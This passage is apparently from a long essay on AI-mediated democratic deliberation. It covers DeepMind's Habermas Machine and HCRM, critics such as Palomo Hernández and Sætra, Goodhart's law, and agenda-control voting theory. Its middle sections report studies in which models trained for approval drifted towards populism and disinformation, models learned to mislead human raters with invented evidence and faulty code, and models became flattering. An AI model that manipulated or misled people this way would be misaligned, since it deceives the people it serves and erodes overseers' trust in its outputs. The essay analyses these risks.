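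Part of this criticism fits the 2022 system better than the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian because the 2022 system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, whereas the Habermas Machine counts rankings. But counting rankings also takes preferences as given. The main problem for his criticism is that participants' views on the underlying questions changed during the process, which should not happen if the process only collected preferences.

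Palomo Hernández replies that an exchange of arguments between peers cannot explain the change, because none took place. He thinks the machine instead imposed a potential agreement based on what it predicted people would accept. But the statements contained arguments taken from other members' opinions, and people may be convinced by an argument they read in a summary. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the machine's wording, so they do not settle which explanation is right. Palomo Hernández himself allows that the machine might encourage people to reflect individually.

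In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he thinks that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the machine's implicit rationality. He connects these problems with the future relationship between AI and practical autonomy, roughly people's ability to decide for themselves what to do.

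According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that deliberation requires "communicative autonomy", and that a system violates it when participants cannot contest how the system represents their views. Whether the Habermas Machine meets this condition depends on which representation he means. The shopkeeper can object to the group statement, and the next draft may address her objection, but she cannot object to the machine's prediction of how she would rank the sixteen candidates because she never sees it. The designers suggest showing participants these predictions so they can correct them during the discussion. That would answer part of Volpe's objection, though correcting a prediction is very different from arguing with the cyclist.

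In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods, developing policy with nobody to talk to except the Habermas Machine. He accepts that Tessler and colleagues' findings are statistically sound, but denies that the people in the pods would be deliberating. He thinks that when people in a real discussion annoy or upset one another, the friction helps them understand the values behind their disagreement. He criticizes the study for measuring agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another.

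The designers have some evidence on understanding from surveys after the sessions, in which participants frequently said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints. Most of the time they felt they had affected the outcome, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These are self-reports, and a participant can learn about the cyclist's view without coming to trust him. The designers concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent from this format, and that people who do not trust one another may find it hard to carry out a policy they support in principle.

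They also defend the caucus as a choice with its own advantages. People who write privately have less reason to say what they think the group wants to hear, and nobody has to attach their name to an unpopular view. A loud participant cannot talk over a quiet one.

But privacy removes only some kinds of dominance. The designers acknowledge that a reward model could misread people who struggle to articulate their views or who communicate most naturally in non-standard English, so the outcome could favour more articulate participants. Because the process is written, someone who speaks persuasively at meetings but finds writing difficult might do worse in it.

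These objections to isolation can also apply to human mediation. A mediator in a pay dispute may spend all day walking between the union's room and the employer's, without the two sides ever exchanging arguments directly. AI can also help people who are talking to one another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls, on which people discuss issues by video. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group considered opposing arguments. A city that accepted Palomo Hernández's objection could have residents meet first and use the Habermas Machine only to draft a statement afterwards.

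### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández thinks Tessler and colleagues misread Habermas when they named their machine after him. For Habermas, people who argue sincerely must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. This does not mean that a good discussion has to end in agreement. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis should each be willing to be convinced, but their discussion may be useful even if they still disagree afterwards.

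Habermas described consensus as "unattainable" in a 2022 article that Palomo Hernández relies on. He held that the outcome of deliberation is only presumed to be rational, so people can always reopen it. Palomo Hernández calls this requirement fallibility and argues that the machine violates it. First, the machine has to produce an agreement to count as working, so its design does not allow for finding that two positions are irreconcilable. Second, it treats the agreement as the outcome of a completed process that is not open to further debate.

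His first step is partly right. The procedure always returns a statement, and participants choose among statements, so a group cannot vote to have none. But its members can record that they still disagree by giving the winning statement a low rating. Most of the divided groups in the 2022 study did not reach unanimity, and Bakker and colleagues reported this as an ordinary result.

The second step is harder to defend. The designers describe the outputs as proposals that people may revise or reject. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, but the process could continue for longer, and every meeting also has to end at some point. A council could misuse a statement by treating it as final, but it could misuse the minutes of a public meeting in the same way.

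The designers also have a broader idea of common ground than their critics suggest. They take the term from linguistics, where it refers to propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Besides a statement of shared values, the result could be a record of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which sets the agenda for a later discussion. It could even be "meta-consensus", in which people do not fully agree with an outcome but accept it as legitimate because the process was fair.

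This reply supports the mediator more than it supports premise (2). Suppose the five residents all endorse the sentence "We agree that the street is dangerous for cyclists, but disagree about whether to remove the parking". They have made a judgement about where the group stands, and they may have good reasons for it. But they have not approved any parking policy, so the council could not count them as five people in favour of the ban.

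Meta-consensus would be more useful to the council because it concerns whether people should accept the outcome. But participants in the experiments rated how far they agreed with a text, which does not show whether those who disagreed would have accepted it as the result of a fair process. The cyclist might give the draft 7 out of 7 because he likes the cycle lane. The shopkeeper might give it 2 but still be willing to accept it, and the researchers would have to ask her separately to find out.

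Most mediation pushes towards agreement. Parents hire a divorce mediator to help them agree on arrangements for their children, and they don't usually object that she favours a settlement. Her goal would be out of place in a parliamentary debate, where part of the opposition's job is to keep disagreements alive. Palomo Hernández's argument is therefore strongest against using the machine as a general model of democracy, and weaker against using it to draft a text that five people have decided they want. He accepts that many of his criticisms also apply to other organized forms of deliberation, though he thinks using AI reproduces or worsens their limitations.

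### Conclusions that other people reached

Suppose all 200 members of the city's assembly have read the arguments, criticized a draft and endorsed a benefits formula. Even if their approval was a judgement reached through reasons, it was not the judgement of the resident who doubts the formula, because she was not a member.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises this problem as an objection to proposals to let small assemblies of citizens make decisions for everyone. She argues that other citizens would have to defer blindly to conclusions they had not reasoned toward. Choosing members who are statistically similar to the public does not solve this. Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so by the end the members may think differently from people who did not take part. The resident cannot assume that someone like her on the assembly decided as she would have.

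Lafont's objection applies equally to assemblies with human facilitators. It also applies to HCRM, though for a different reason. Residents who vote for a rule without understanding how it works have made a choice for themselves, but they defer to the rule in every case they have not considered.

The designers' best answer is to let many more people take part. A policy may affect far more people than took part in discussing it, and the designers argue that technology for very large groups could narrow this gap. They frame the problem with a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who thinks that political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation are hard to achieve together. For example, many voters in a national election will not have thought carefully about the issues, even if everyone has an equal vote. A citizens' assembly can give its members time to think,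 but it leaves out most of the public.

Adding people reduces blind deference only if taking part still involves reasoning. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Palomo Hernández quotes, proposes giving up the ideal of "all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and settling for an approximation. Palomo Hernández answers that using the Habermas Machine for this would lower the standard for deliberation to a minimum. The disagreement is partly about what people would do otherwise. Spending 15 minutes writing opinions and criticizing a draft is an improvement if 20,000 residents would otherwise have filled in a yes-or-no ballot, but it may be a loss if they would have gone to well-run local meetings.

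A different remedy is to rely on organizations. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticize the belief that technology can repair democratic processes, and discuss the Habermas Machine together with the European Union's citizens' panels. They argue mainly that such projects depoliticize, presenting conflicts between groups as problems that a better procedure could solve, and disintermediate, cutting out the parties, unions and movements that normally stand between individuals and the state. Oleart and Palomo Hernández want mass politics instead.

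On the parking question, a shopkeepers' association and a cycling campaign might each have collected evidence, argued in the local paper and put pressure on councillors. The machine takes input from one shopkeeper and one cyclist as individuals. Organizations also reduce the problem that worries Lafont. A tenant who has no time to study the benefits formula may defer to her tenants' union, but she keeps some control because she can ask its officers for their reasons, vote them out or leave.

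The charge of disintermediation accurately describes the experiments, in which nobody represented an organization. It applies equally to any assembly that selects its members by lottery, and the European panels show that the problem also arises without language models. The charge is weaker as a prediction that the technology must bypass organizations. The designers suggest, more speculatively, that the machine could help political parties negotiate the wording of legislation. An association could also use it to find out what its members want before arguing with others.

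Depoliticization is harder to assess. A conflict over parking may be a misunderstanding that a good statement can clear up, or it may be a conflict of interests between people who drive and people who don't. Any mediator can do harm in the second case by finding words that make the conflict look smaller than it is. The cyclist and the shopkeeper might both endorse a statement, then discover when the council paints the road that they still want different things.

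### Objections specific to an AI mediator

A human mediator can explain her draft. If the shopkeeper asks why it mentions fewer parking spaces but not disabled parking, she can say that nobody raised disabled parking or that she forgot it, and the shopkeeper can judge whether to believe her. She may lie or misremember, but the participants can hold her responsible. The only explanation for the Habermas Machine's choice of draft is that the draft was predicted to win an election, which gives the shopkeeper no reason to think that leaving out disabled parking was right.

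The designers write that language models can handle such varied opinions because they do not follow fixed rules when they write, but that their opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of the output. They propose building principles of fairness into the design and using interpretability tools, which help people examine how a model works, to check that the mediator follows those principles. Such checks could show that the mediator treats the shopkeeper's opinion fairly, but they would not by themselves give her someone to argue with.

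Machine authorship may also affect how critically people read. Participants judged the machine's statements less biased than those of human mediators. Sætra worries that people who think a statement is neutral will be less likely to engage with its substance, and may treat the machine as a solution to political disagreement. The experiments give some reason to doubt that this happened on a large scale, since participants wrote critiques and usually preferred the statements that took account of them, although the procedure had asked for the critiques.

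The designers have the opposite worry, that people might reject a good statement because a machine wrote it, since some people distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans. If either worry is correct, ratings depend partly on who wrote the text, so they are weaker evidence of a judgement about what it proposes. Sætra calls for research on whether people evaluate identical statements differently when they come from an AI and from a human. Researchers could show two groups the same parking statement, attributed to an AI for one group and to a human for the other, and compare people's reasons as well as their ratings.

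The other difference is scale. A person cannot read a thousand opinions and write a fair summary in an afternoon, so nobody asks a human mediator to do it. A language model can at least produce a text that looks like such a summary. The designers say that a statement combining a thousand opinions is already hard to evaluate, for example when checking whether the model made some of them up. The shopkeeper could check this in a group of five by asking the other four. With a thousand people, she can still judge whether an argument in the statement is good, but she may not be able to tell whether any of her neighbours made it.

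## Approval obtained by optimizing for approval

Premise (3) requires that the system did not manufacture people's approval of its policy. Both DeepMind systems optimized for approval, so their high scores are partly a sign that the optimization worked. The policies may still be good, but the scores are weaker evidence of that than they would be if the systems had not optimized for approval.

### Goodhart's law and the best of sixteen drafts

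Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, applies the law to reward models. If a program optimizes too hard for a high score, it may find outputs that score well with the reward model but badly with people.

The same thing can happen with people's real approval. Suppose approval of a draft group statement is the sum of two things: merit, meaning how good the statement would be for the group, and surface appeal, such as confident or flattering wording. A system writes sixteen drafts, as the Habermas Machine does, and returns the one with the highest approval. To keep the sums simple, assume that the system predicts approval perfectly, that merit and appeal follow bell curves centred on zero, and that merit has a standard deviation (a measure of spread)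 of 1. The highest of sixteen random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the middle. If $M$ is merit and $A$ is approval, the winner's expected merit is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{winner}}] = 1.77 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(M,A)}{\text{SD}(A)}$$

The covariance on top is positive if drafts with more merit tend to get more approval, and negative if they tend to get less.

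| How surface appeal varies | Winner's approval | Winner's merit |
|---|---|---|
| As much as merit, and independently of it | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Twice as much as merit, and independently of it | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| Twice as much as merit, with a correlation of −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.22 |

In the first case, choosing by approval works well, giving the group 1.25 compared with 1.77 from choosing directly by merit. In the second case, the winner is more popular but has less merit, because approval now depends more on appeal than on merit. The third case might arise if the better drafts mention costs that people would rather not read about. The winner then has less merit than an average draft, although people like it much more. When appeal varies twice as much as merit, this happens whenever the correlation between the two is below −0.5.

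If a person writes a single draft and it scores 2.50, that suggests she writes good drafts. In the first case, a program can expect the same score by choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen average drafts, so the score is weaker evidence of merit when it comes from a search. It is still some evidence, since the winner is better than the average draft in two of the three cases. But someone who sees only the approval cannot tell which case applies.

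Real searches can help at first and do harm later, although with bell curves a longer search only magnifies the effect of a short one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a program writes a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward model ranks the good output above the mediocre one but gives the bad one the highest score. The example is about reinforcement learning, but its numbers can also be used to calculate what would happen if the program wrote several drafts and returned the top scorer. One draft has an average acceptability of 0.74. The best of four averages 0.84, because four drafts usually include a good one, which the reward model ranks above the mediocre ones. The best of sixteen averages 0.76 and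 the best of a hundred only 0.47, because a hundred drafts include at least one bad one 87% of the time.

Larger studies have found this rise and fall too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among several outputs. It says that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the damage, but that each round helps less. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites work on a worse possibility, in which the reward model's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, so a long search mostly finds the enormous ones. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models can reduce some of these problems.

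The Habermas Machine searches only sixteen drafts, and choosing among them by simulated election did raise real people's endorsement. The search therefore did not exploit errors in the reward model so badly that people disliked the result. It is harder to tell whether the election selected drafts for their merit or their appeal.

### Two ways to win more approval

A system can raise approval by offering people something better, by changing how the offer looks, or by changing what people want. For example, a bus company that wants better ratings can run more buses or make its timetable look more cheerful. Premise (3) is mainly a worry about systems changing how the offer looks or what people want.

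HCRM could influence votes only through what it paid people and how those payments affected everyone's contributions. It could not use language to describe itself or argue about fairness. Its inputs did not include anyone's vote, so it could not pay its supporters more than its opponents.

This is a good reason to say that HCRM did not manufacture approval. But "something better" here means better for the person voting. If merit includes fairness to the head player, generous payments to the three tail players can be a form of surface appeal. Optimizing for votes may then produce generosity to the majority before it produces fairness.

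A mediator that writes can do both. On the shopping street, it could find a plan that gives the shopkeeper and the cyclist more of what each asked for, such as a cycle lane with two disabled parking bays. It could also describe a plan that removes all the parking as "making the street welcoming for every customer".

Tessler and colleagues ran one experiment that helps to separate the two. After 245 people in 50 groups had written critiques, they ranked revised statements, some from a version of the machine that was given the critiques and some from a version that was not. They preferred the statements that drew on the critiques, even after the researchers controlled for length. Both versions could write equally well, so the advantage probably came from the content of the critiques. That is mostly evidence of a better offer, although a critic can also like a statement that mentions her complaint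 without giving her anything she asked for.

The length of the statements also had some effect on the ratings. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but the machine's lead in endorsement remained after a statistical control for length. That control does not account for tone or flattery, which are harder to measure.

The process also changed what people thought. In 30.1% of discussions, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's. In 66.6%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly had moved further towards the other members' starting positions. Tessler and colleagues think a good statement allowed people to shift, but the same pattern would appear if people shifted for some other reason and then liked the statement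 more.

A change of mind does not by itself make premise (3) false, because deliberation is supposed to change minds. The change also may not depend on the machine. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure caused at least part of it. The change would be a problem if the machine had steered people in a direction of its own.

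### The checks for slanted statements

To look for such steering, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between a sentence agreeing with a proposal, such as raising taxes, and a sentence rejecting it. Of the machine's group statements, 96% fell within the range of the group's own opinions, so its statements were rarely more extreme than all of the members' opinions.

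They then counted how many of each group's statements fell on the majority's side of the group's middle opinion. If slanted statements were pulling people towards the majority, groups that had seen more of them should have moved further that way, but the researchers found no reliable relationship (estimate 0.058, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37). They ran the same test in the virtual citizens' assembly for statements that leaned towards "agree", and again found no reliable relationship (estimate 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.152).

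A simple partisan slant does not seem to explain the assembly's changes of opinion either. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. But support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

These results make it unlikely that the machine had a strong lean and people simply followed it, but they don't rule out weaker or subtler effects. Given its standard error, the estimate of 0.11 is compatible with no effect or with an effect of about 0.25. The position scores were also rough. They correlated at 0.64 with the positions participants had reported on a rating scale, and errors of this kind tend to make a real relationship look smaller than it is.

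The method also compares groups with one another, but this comparison would reveal little if the machine had slanted its statements by the same amount in every group.

A statement can sit exactly in the middle of the line and still mislead, because the line measures only position between two ends. Suppose the parking statement says that the council should remove half the spaces, which is a fair midpoint between the shopkeeper and the cyclist. If it leaves out the shopkeeper's point about customers who have trouble walking, the group may settle on half without considering the strongest reason for keeping more. The position score would be the same with or without that point.

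### What happens when systems learn to win people over

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models directly for voter approval in simulated election campaigns, then looked at what else changed. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote campaign statements for real candidates based on their biographies. GPT-4o mini played twenty voters with different life stories, who commented on pairs of statements and chose one from each pair. El and Zou then trained the models on the statements that most voters had chosen. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the voters' comments.

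After training, the models wrote statements for 1,024 new candidates. Another language model checked the statements for disinformation and for populist rhetoric that sets "the people" against an enemy.

| Model and training | Votes won against the untrained model | Disinformation, before and after | Populism, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.7%, 7.0% | 26.7%, 30.0% |
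| Qwen, choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Llama, choices only | 54.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 25.0% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody asked them for disinformation. In one example, the model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward.

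The effects are smaller than El and Zou's abstract suggests. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. The 22.3% is a relative increase, equal to about 13 more statements containing disinformation per thousand. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by traits such as age, education and income, the average change in disinformation was zero, but populism still rose by an average of 19.3%. The rise in populism is therefore the more dependable result, though populist language is not necessarily false and can express what people really feel.

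All these voters were simulated. El and Zou tested real people only on product descriptions, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share that the Habermas Machine won against human mediators. The share of descriptions with misleading claims rose from 2.3% to 2.6% after training, a change well within the variation between runs of the check. People can therefore prefer a text about 56% of the time whether it is better for them or comes from a model that has learned to sell.

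Testing whether training for approval misleads people requires a task with known right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. A model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a computer program. The researchers trained the models on rewards that imitated human judgements, then paid people to decide whether the outputs were correct, with more money for correct decisions.

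Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness hardly improved. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

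Raters had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words and ten minutes for a program. The models were also small and are now old. But Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and did not try to make the models deceptive.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had an advantage over these raters because they knew their own opinions and could tell whether a statement reflected them. But the cyclist is much less able to judge a claim that removing the parking will not hurt the shops. A machine that gains endorsement by making such claims could mislead him just as Wen and colleagues' models misled their raters. Benefits formulas raise the same problem, because few voters can check a forecast of what a formula will cost.

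More recent models can change people's views on policy through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

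The difference came largely from the number of claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making more false claims.

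In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. So the effect extends to what people do with their money, as well as what they tell researchers.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed these systems to argue for a fixed position, whereas the Habermas Machine has no position to argue for. The study shows what a system can do with words, but it does not show that a mediator trained for endorsement would do the same. Some of this persuasion may also be proper, since a person who changes her mind after reading 37 true and relevant facts has been given good reasons.

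When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a city held its ballot on the day of such a conversation, most of the support gained from it might disappear within the year, while the benefits formula remained in force.

### Acceptance that a power produces for itself

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that when people accept a justification for coercive power over them, their acceptance does not count in the power's favour if that same power produced it. He called this the critical theory principle. For example, a landowner who pays the only teacher in the valley to tell children that landowners are born to rule cannot later defend his rule by pointing out that everyone believes in it.

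Simmons's objection to indoctrination is similar, but Williams also suggested testing a particular belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. The valley's adults might well give up theirs once they learned who had paid the teacher.

The hard part is deciding what counts as producing acceptance. Every government runs or regulates schools, where most citizens learn that elections are good. If all influence counted, no government could appeal to its citizens' beliefs to justify its power. The test helps here because most people can learn where their belief in elections came from and still hold it.

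HCRM passes fairly easily, even though it had real power over the players' earnings and its payouts caused their votes. Suppose a tail player learned that a computer had played millions of practice games to find a rule that people like her would vote for. She would still have her original reason for preferring the rule, which is that it paid her well. She might be less happy to learn that it pays almost nothing to people who contribute less than half, but then she would be objecting to the rule itself rather than to how she came to like it.

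The answer could change if a rule like HCRM governed a town for thirty years. Children who grew up under it might come to believe that anyone who contributes less than half deserves nothing, only because they had never known anything else. Their acceptance would then do little to justify the rule. The same problem arises with long-standing tax systems, but a game of twenty rounds is too short to produce it.

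The principle doesn't apply to the Habermas Machine experiments, because the machine had no coercive power. It applies when somebody with power uses the result. Suppose the council wants to remove the parking. It pays for the mediation, the machine's statements move people towards removal, and the council cites their endorsement to defend its decision. That endorsement counts if the statements moved people with an argument they still find convincing, but not if the statements moved them by leaving out the shopkeeper's point, even if nobody at the council intended this.

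Participants in the experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but that is only part of what the test covers. Researchers could show people the rejected drafts and the predicted rankings, explain that the machine had chosen the draft it predicted they would like best, and ask them to rate the statement again. If endorsement stayed about the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the machine had not manufactured it. The experiment would take little extra work, because the machine already produces the drafts and rankings.

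### Politicians also optimize for votes

Politicians test slogans, drop unpopular promises and pay for help to sound better. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues point out in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that campaigns try to shape voters' beliefs through advertising, media appearances and canvassing. If trying to win votes were enough to invalidate voters' approval, hardly any elected government would be legitimate.

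This is a strong objection to the claim that optimizing for approval always breaks premise (3). It does less to defend a particular system, because elections have protections that an AI system may lack.

The most important difference is that politicians have rivals who can answer back. If a candidate hides the cost of her pension plan, her opponent has a strong reason to mention it. When people vote on the Habermas Machine's statements, all the options come from the same system, so no statement loses votes to another because of a flaw they all share. HCRM did face rivals, including trained human referees, but none of them could point out its low payments to people who contribute little.

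Having a rival is not enough of a safeguard if nobody checks what either side says. Competing for votes made El and Zou's models more populist, but their simulated voters had only the statements in front of them. Real voters can look things up, and El and Zou suggest that their feedback might therefore penalize invented facts. In elections, journalists do much of this checking by comparing a candidate's claims with the record, or what she told farmers with what she told commuters. A city could allow similar scrutiny of a mediator by publishing its rejected drafts and letting the shopkeepers' association criticize the winning one before anyone votes.

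Scale matters too, though perhaps less than it seems. A campaign might test a dozen slogans on a few focus groups, whereas an AI system can write and score new drafts for every group and every question. It could also hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once, but it has to get people's attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation unless someone paid them.

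Predicting individuals is probably the least worrying difference at present. The Habermas Machine uses what each member has written to predict how that member will rank each draft, and most canvassers know less than that about a voter. But it uses the predictions to choose one text for everybody, so it cannot promise different things to different members. Summerfield and colleagues also found little evidence that tailoring works when they reviewed it. None of the three trials that directly compared AI-tailored political messages with untailored ones found a significant difference, though those trials used models that are now several generations old.

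Individual prediction would be a more serious concern if the AI spoke to people separately. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that an AI could coach participants one at a time before the group begins, such as by helping them express their views. It also warns that any interaction that builds rapport carries an added risk of manipulation. Summerfield and colleagues describe one way this could happen without anyone intending it. People tend to reward replies that echo their own views, so models that learn from human feedback become more flattering. If the AI agreed with every participant in these separate sessions, they might not notice, because they would not be talking to one another.

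### Testing with votes from outside the training data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging a finished system by human ratings that played no part in its training. Koster and colleagues did this by recruiting new players for each round of elections. Tessler and colleagues also recruited new participants, and they kept twelve topics out of the machine's training to test it on unfamiliar ones.

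Suppose now that the system in the selection example predicts imperfectly, so that each draft's predicted approval is the sum of merit, surface appeal and prediction error, which vary equally and independently. The best of sixteen drafts then has an average predicted approval of 3.06, and each part contributes 1.02. In a test with new voters, its average approval would be only 2.04, because the system's errors don't affect them. The drop reveals the prediction error, but the test doesn't reveal the surface appeal that makes up half of the remaining approval, because new voters are as open to it as anyone else.

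New votes therefore protect well against a system that has learned to exploit quirks of its reward model, but poorly against one that has learned to exploit human weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the training rewards came from other people's judgements, and the models still misled the new raters.

The protection also weakens with repeated use. If a city tried twenty versions of its benefits formula, each on a fresh panel, and published only the best result, it would be selecting for approval again, this time with real votes. Koster and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by reporting HCRM's results against each of its rivals.

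A better test would change the conditions as well as the voters. The city could let opponents of the formula make their case, tell people how the AI arrived at it, and hold a second ballot a year later, giving any effect of the wording time to fade. If support fell from 60% to 45%, officials would have good reason to think that some of the original approval was a response to the presentation, though they would need to rule out other causes, such as a rise in the formula's cost.

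## Who sets the options, and what the outvoted are owed

Premise (4) requires that people had equal control over the options, and that the procedure treated those who lost the vote as equals. A cook who offers her guests only liver or tripe lets them choose freely between the two, but she has made most of the decision for them. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which options go to a vote.

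### One proposer and a poor alternative

Suppose three residents vote on how much to spend on a park, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their favourite levels are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each votes for whichever option is closer to her favourite. Spending is now 0.2. The parks director wants 0.9, and only she may make a proposal.

If the director proposes 0.9, she loses. The middle resident votes no because her favourite level is 0.4 away from the proposal and only 0.3 away from the present level of 0.2. The resident who wants 0.3 also votes no. The director therefore proposes 0.79, which is 0.29 from the middle resident's favourite and so slightly closer than the present level. The middle resident votes yes, and the proposal passes by two votes to one.

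Nobody cheated or put pressure on the voters. But if one of them could have proposed 0.5, it would have beaten 0.79 by two to one. It would also have beaten 0.2 and every other level, because it is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of take-it-or-leave-it vote. They had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe their service deserves more money. Their main finding is that the proposer gains when the fallback (what happens if the proposal is rejected) is bad for voters. If park spending were already 0.4, the director could get no more than about 0.6. If it were zero, she could get the full 0.9.

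In one example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve. If the old one is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new bridge even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. Voters may even be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

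The deliberately simple model assumes one vote, full turnout and a proposer who knows what every voter wants. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A real parks director has to guess how far she can go and still win the vote. A council with an AI model that predicts each resident's vote would have much less to guess, so AI could make the assumption of a fully informed proposer more realistic.

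The director wants 0.9, whereas a system that optimizes for approval chooses whatever wins the most votes, which can lead it away from the median voter in a different way. Against a fallback of 0.2, a proposal of 0.3 wins all three votes, while 0.5 wins only two. The system would therefore choose 0.3, although residents would prefer 0.5 to 0.3 by two to one.

HCRM was trained to win as many predicted votes as possible against a single alternative. The rule that does best in that contest might not be the one most people would choose from the full range of rules.

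### Majorities that go round in a circle

The park has a level of spending that beats all the others. Many policies have no such winner. Suppose three people divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each wants as many as possible:

- (60, 0, 40) loses to (0, 50, 50), because the second and third people gain.
- (0, 50, 50) loses to (40, 60, 0), because the first and second people gain.
- (40, 60, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), because the first and third people gain.

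The third vote brings them back to where they began. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0). Whatever the division, someone can propose taking all the coins from one person who has some and sharing them between the other two, who will both vote yes.

McKelvey (1976) proved a much more general result in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Suppose policies can vary in at least two ways, such as how much benefit to pay and how quickly to withdraw it as income rises. Each voter has a favourite combination and always votes for the option closer to it, without thinking about later votes. If every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever controls the order of the proposals can then get any result.

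The theorem does not apply to the park, where spending varies along only one dimension and 0.5 is safe. With more dimensions, a safe policy is unusual. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, generalized the theorem and concluded that a series of majority votes can be expected to lead from almost any policy to almost any other.

A chair who adapts her proposals as she goes can exploit this quickly. Suppose she and three committee members share 100 coins. Only she may make proposals, and a proposal passes if at least two of the three members vote for it.

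| | Chair | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| After the first vote | 32 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| After the second vote | 64 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| After the third vote | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each time, she takes everything from the member who has the most (or from one of them, if there is a tie), gives each of the other two one coin and keeps the rest. Every proposal passes by two to one, but all three members end up far worse off than when they started.

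These members are short-sighted, since they take a coin now and ignore the next vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that farsighted voters may do no better. In its model, the chair can adjust each proposal to the result of the previous vote, and everyone knows when voting will end. At each stage, a majority prefers the final outcome that would follow a yes vote to the one that would follow a no vote, so the chair still gets her favourite policy. When members can trade money as well as policies, three rounds are enough for her to get it under majority rule.

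The deadline helps the chair. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which members can always reopen a decision and the chair has far less power.

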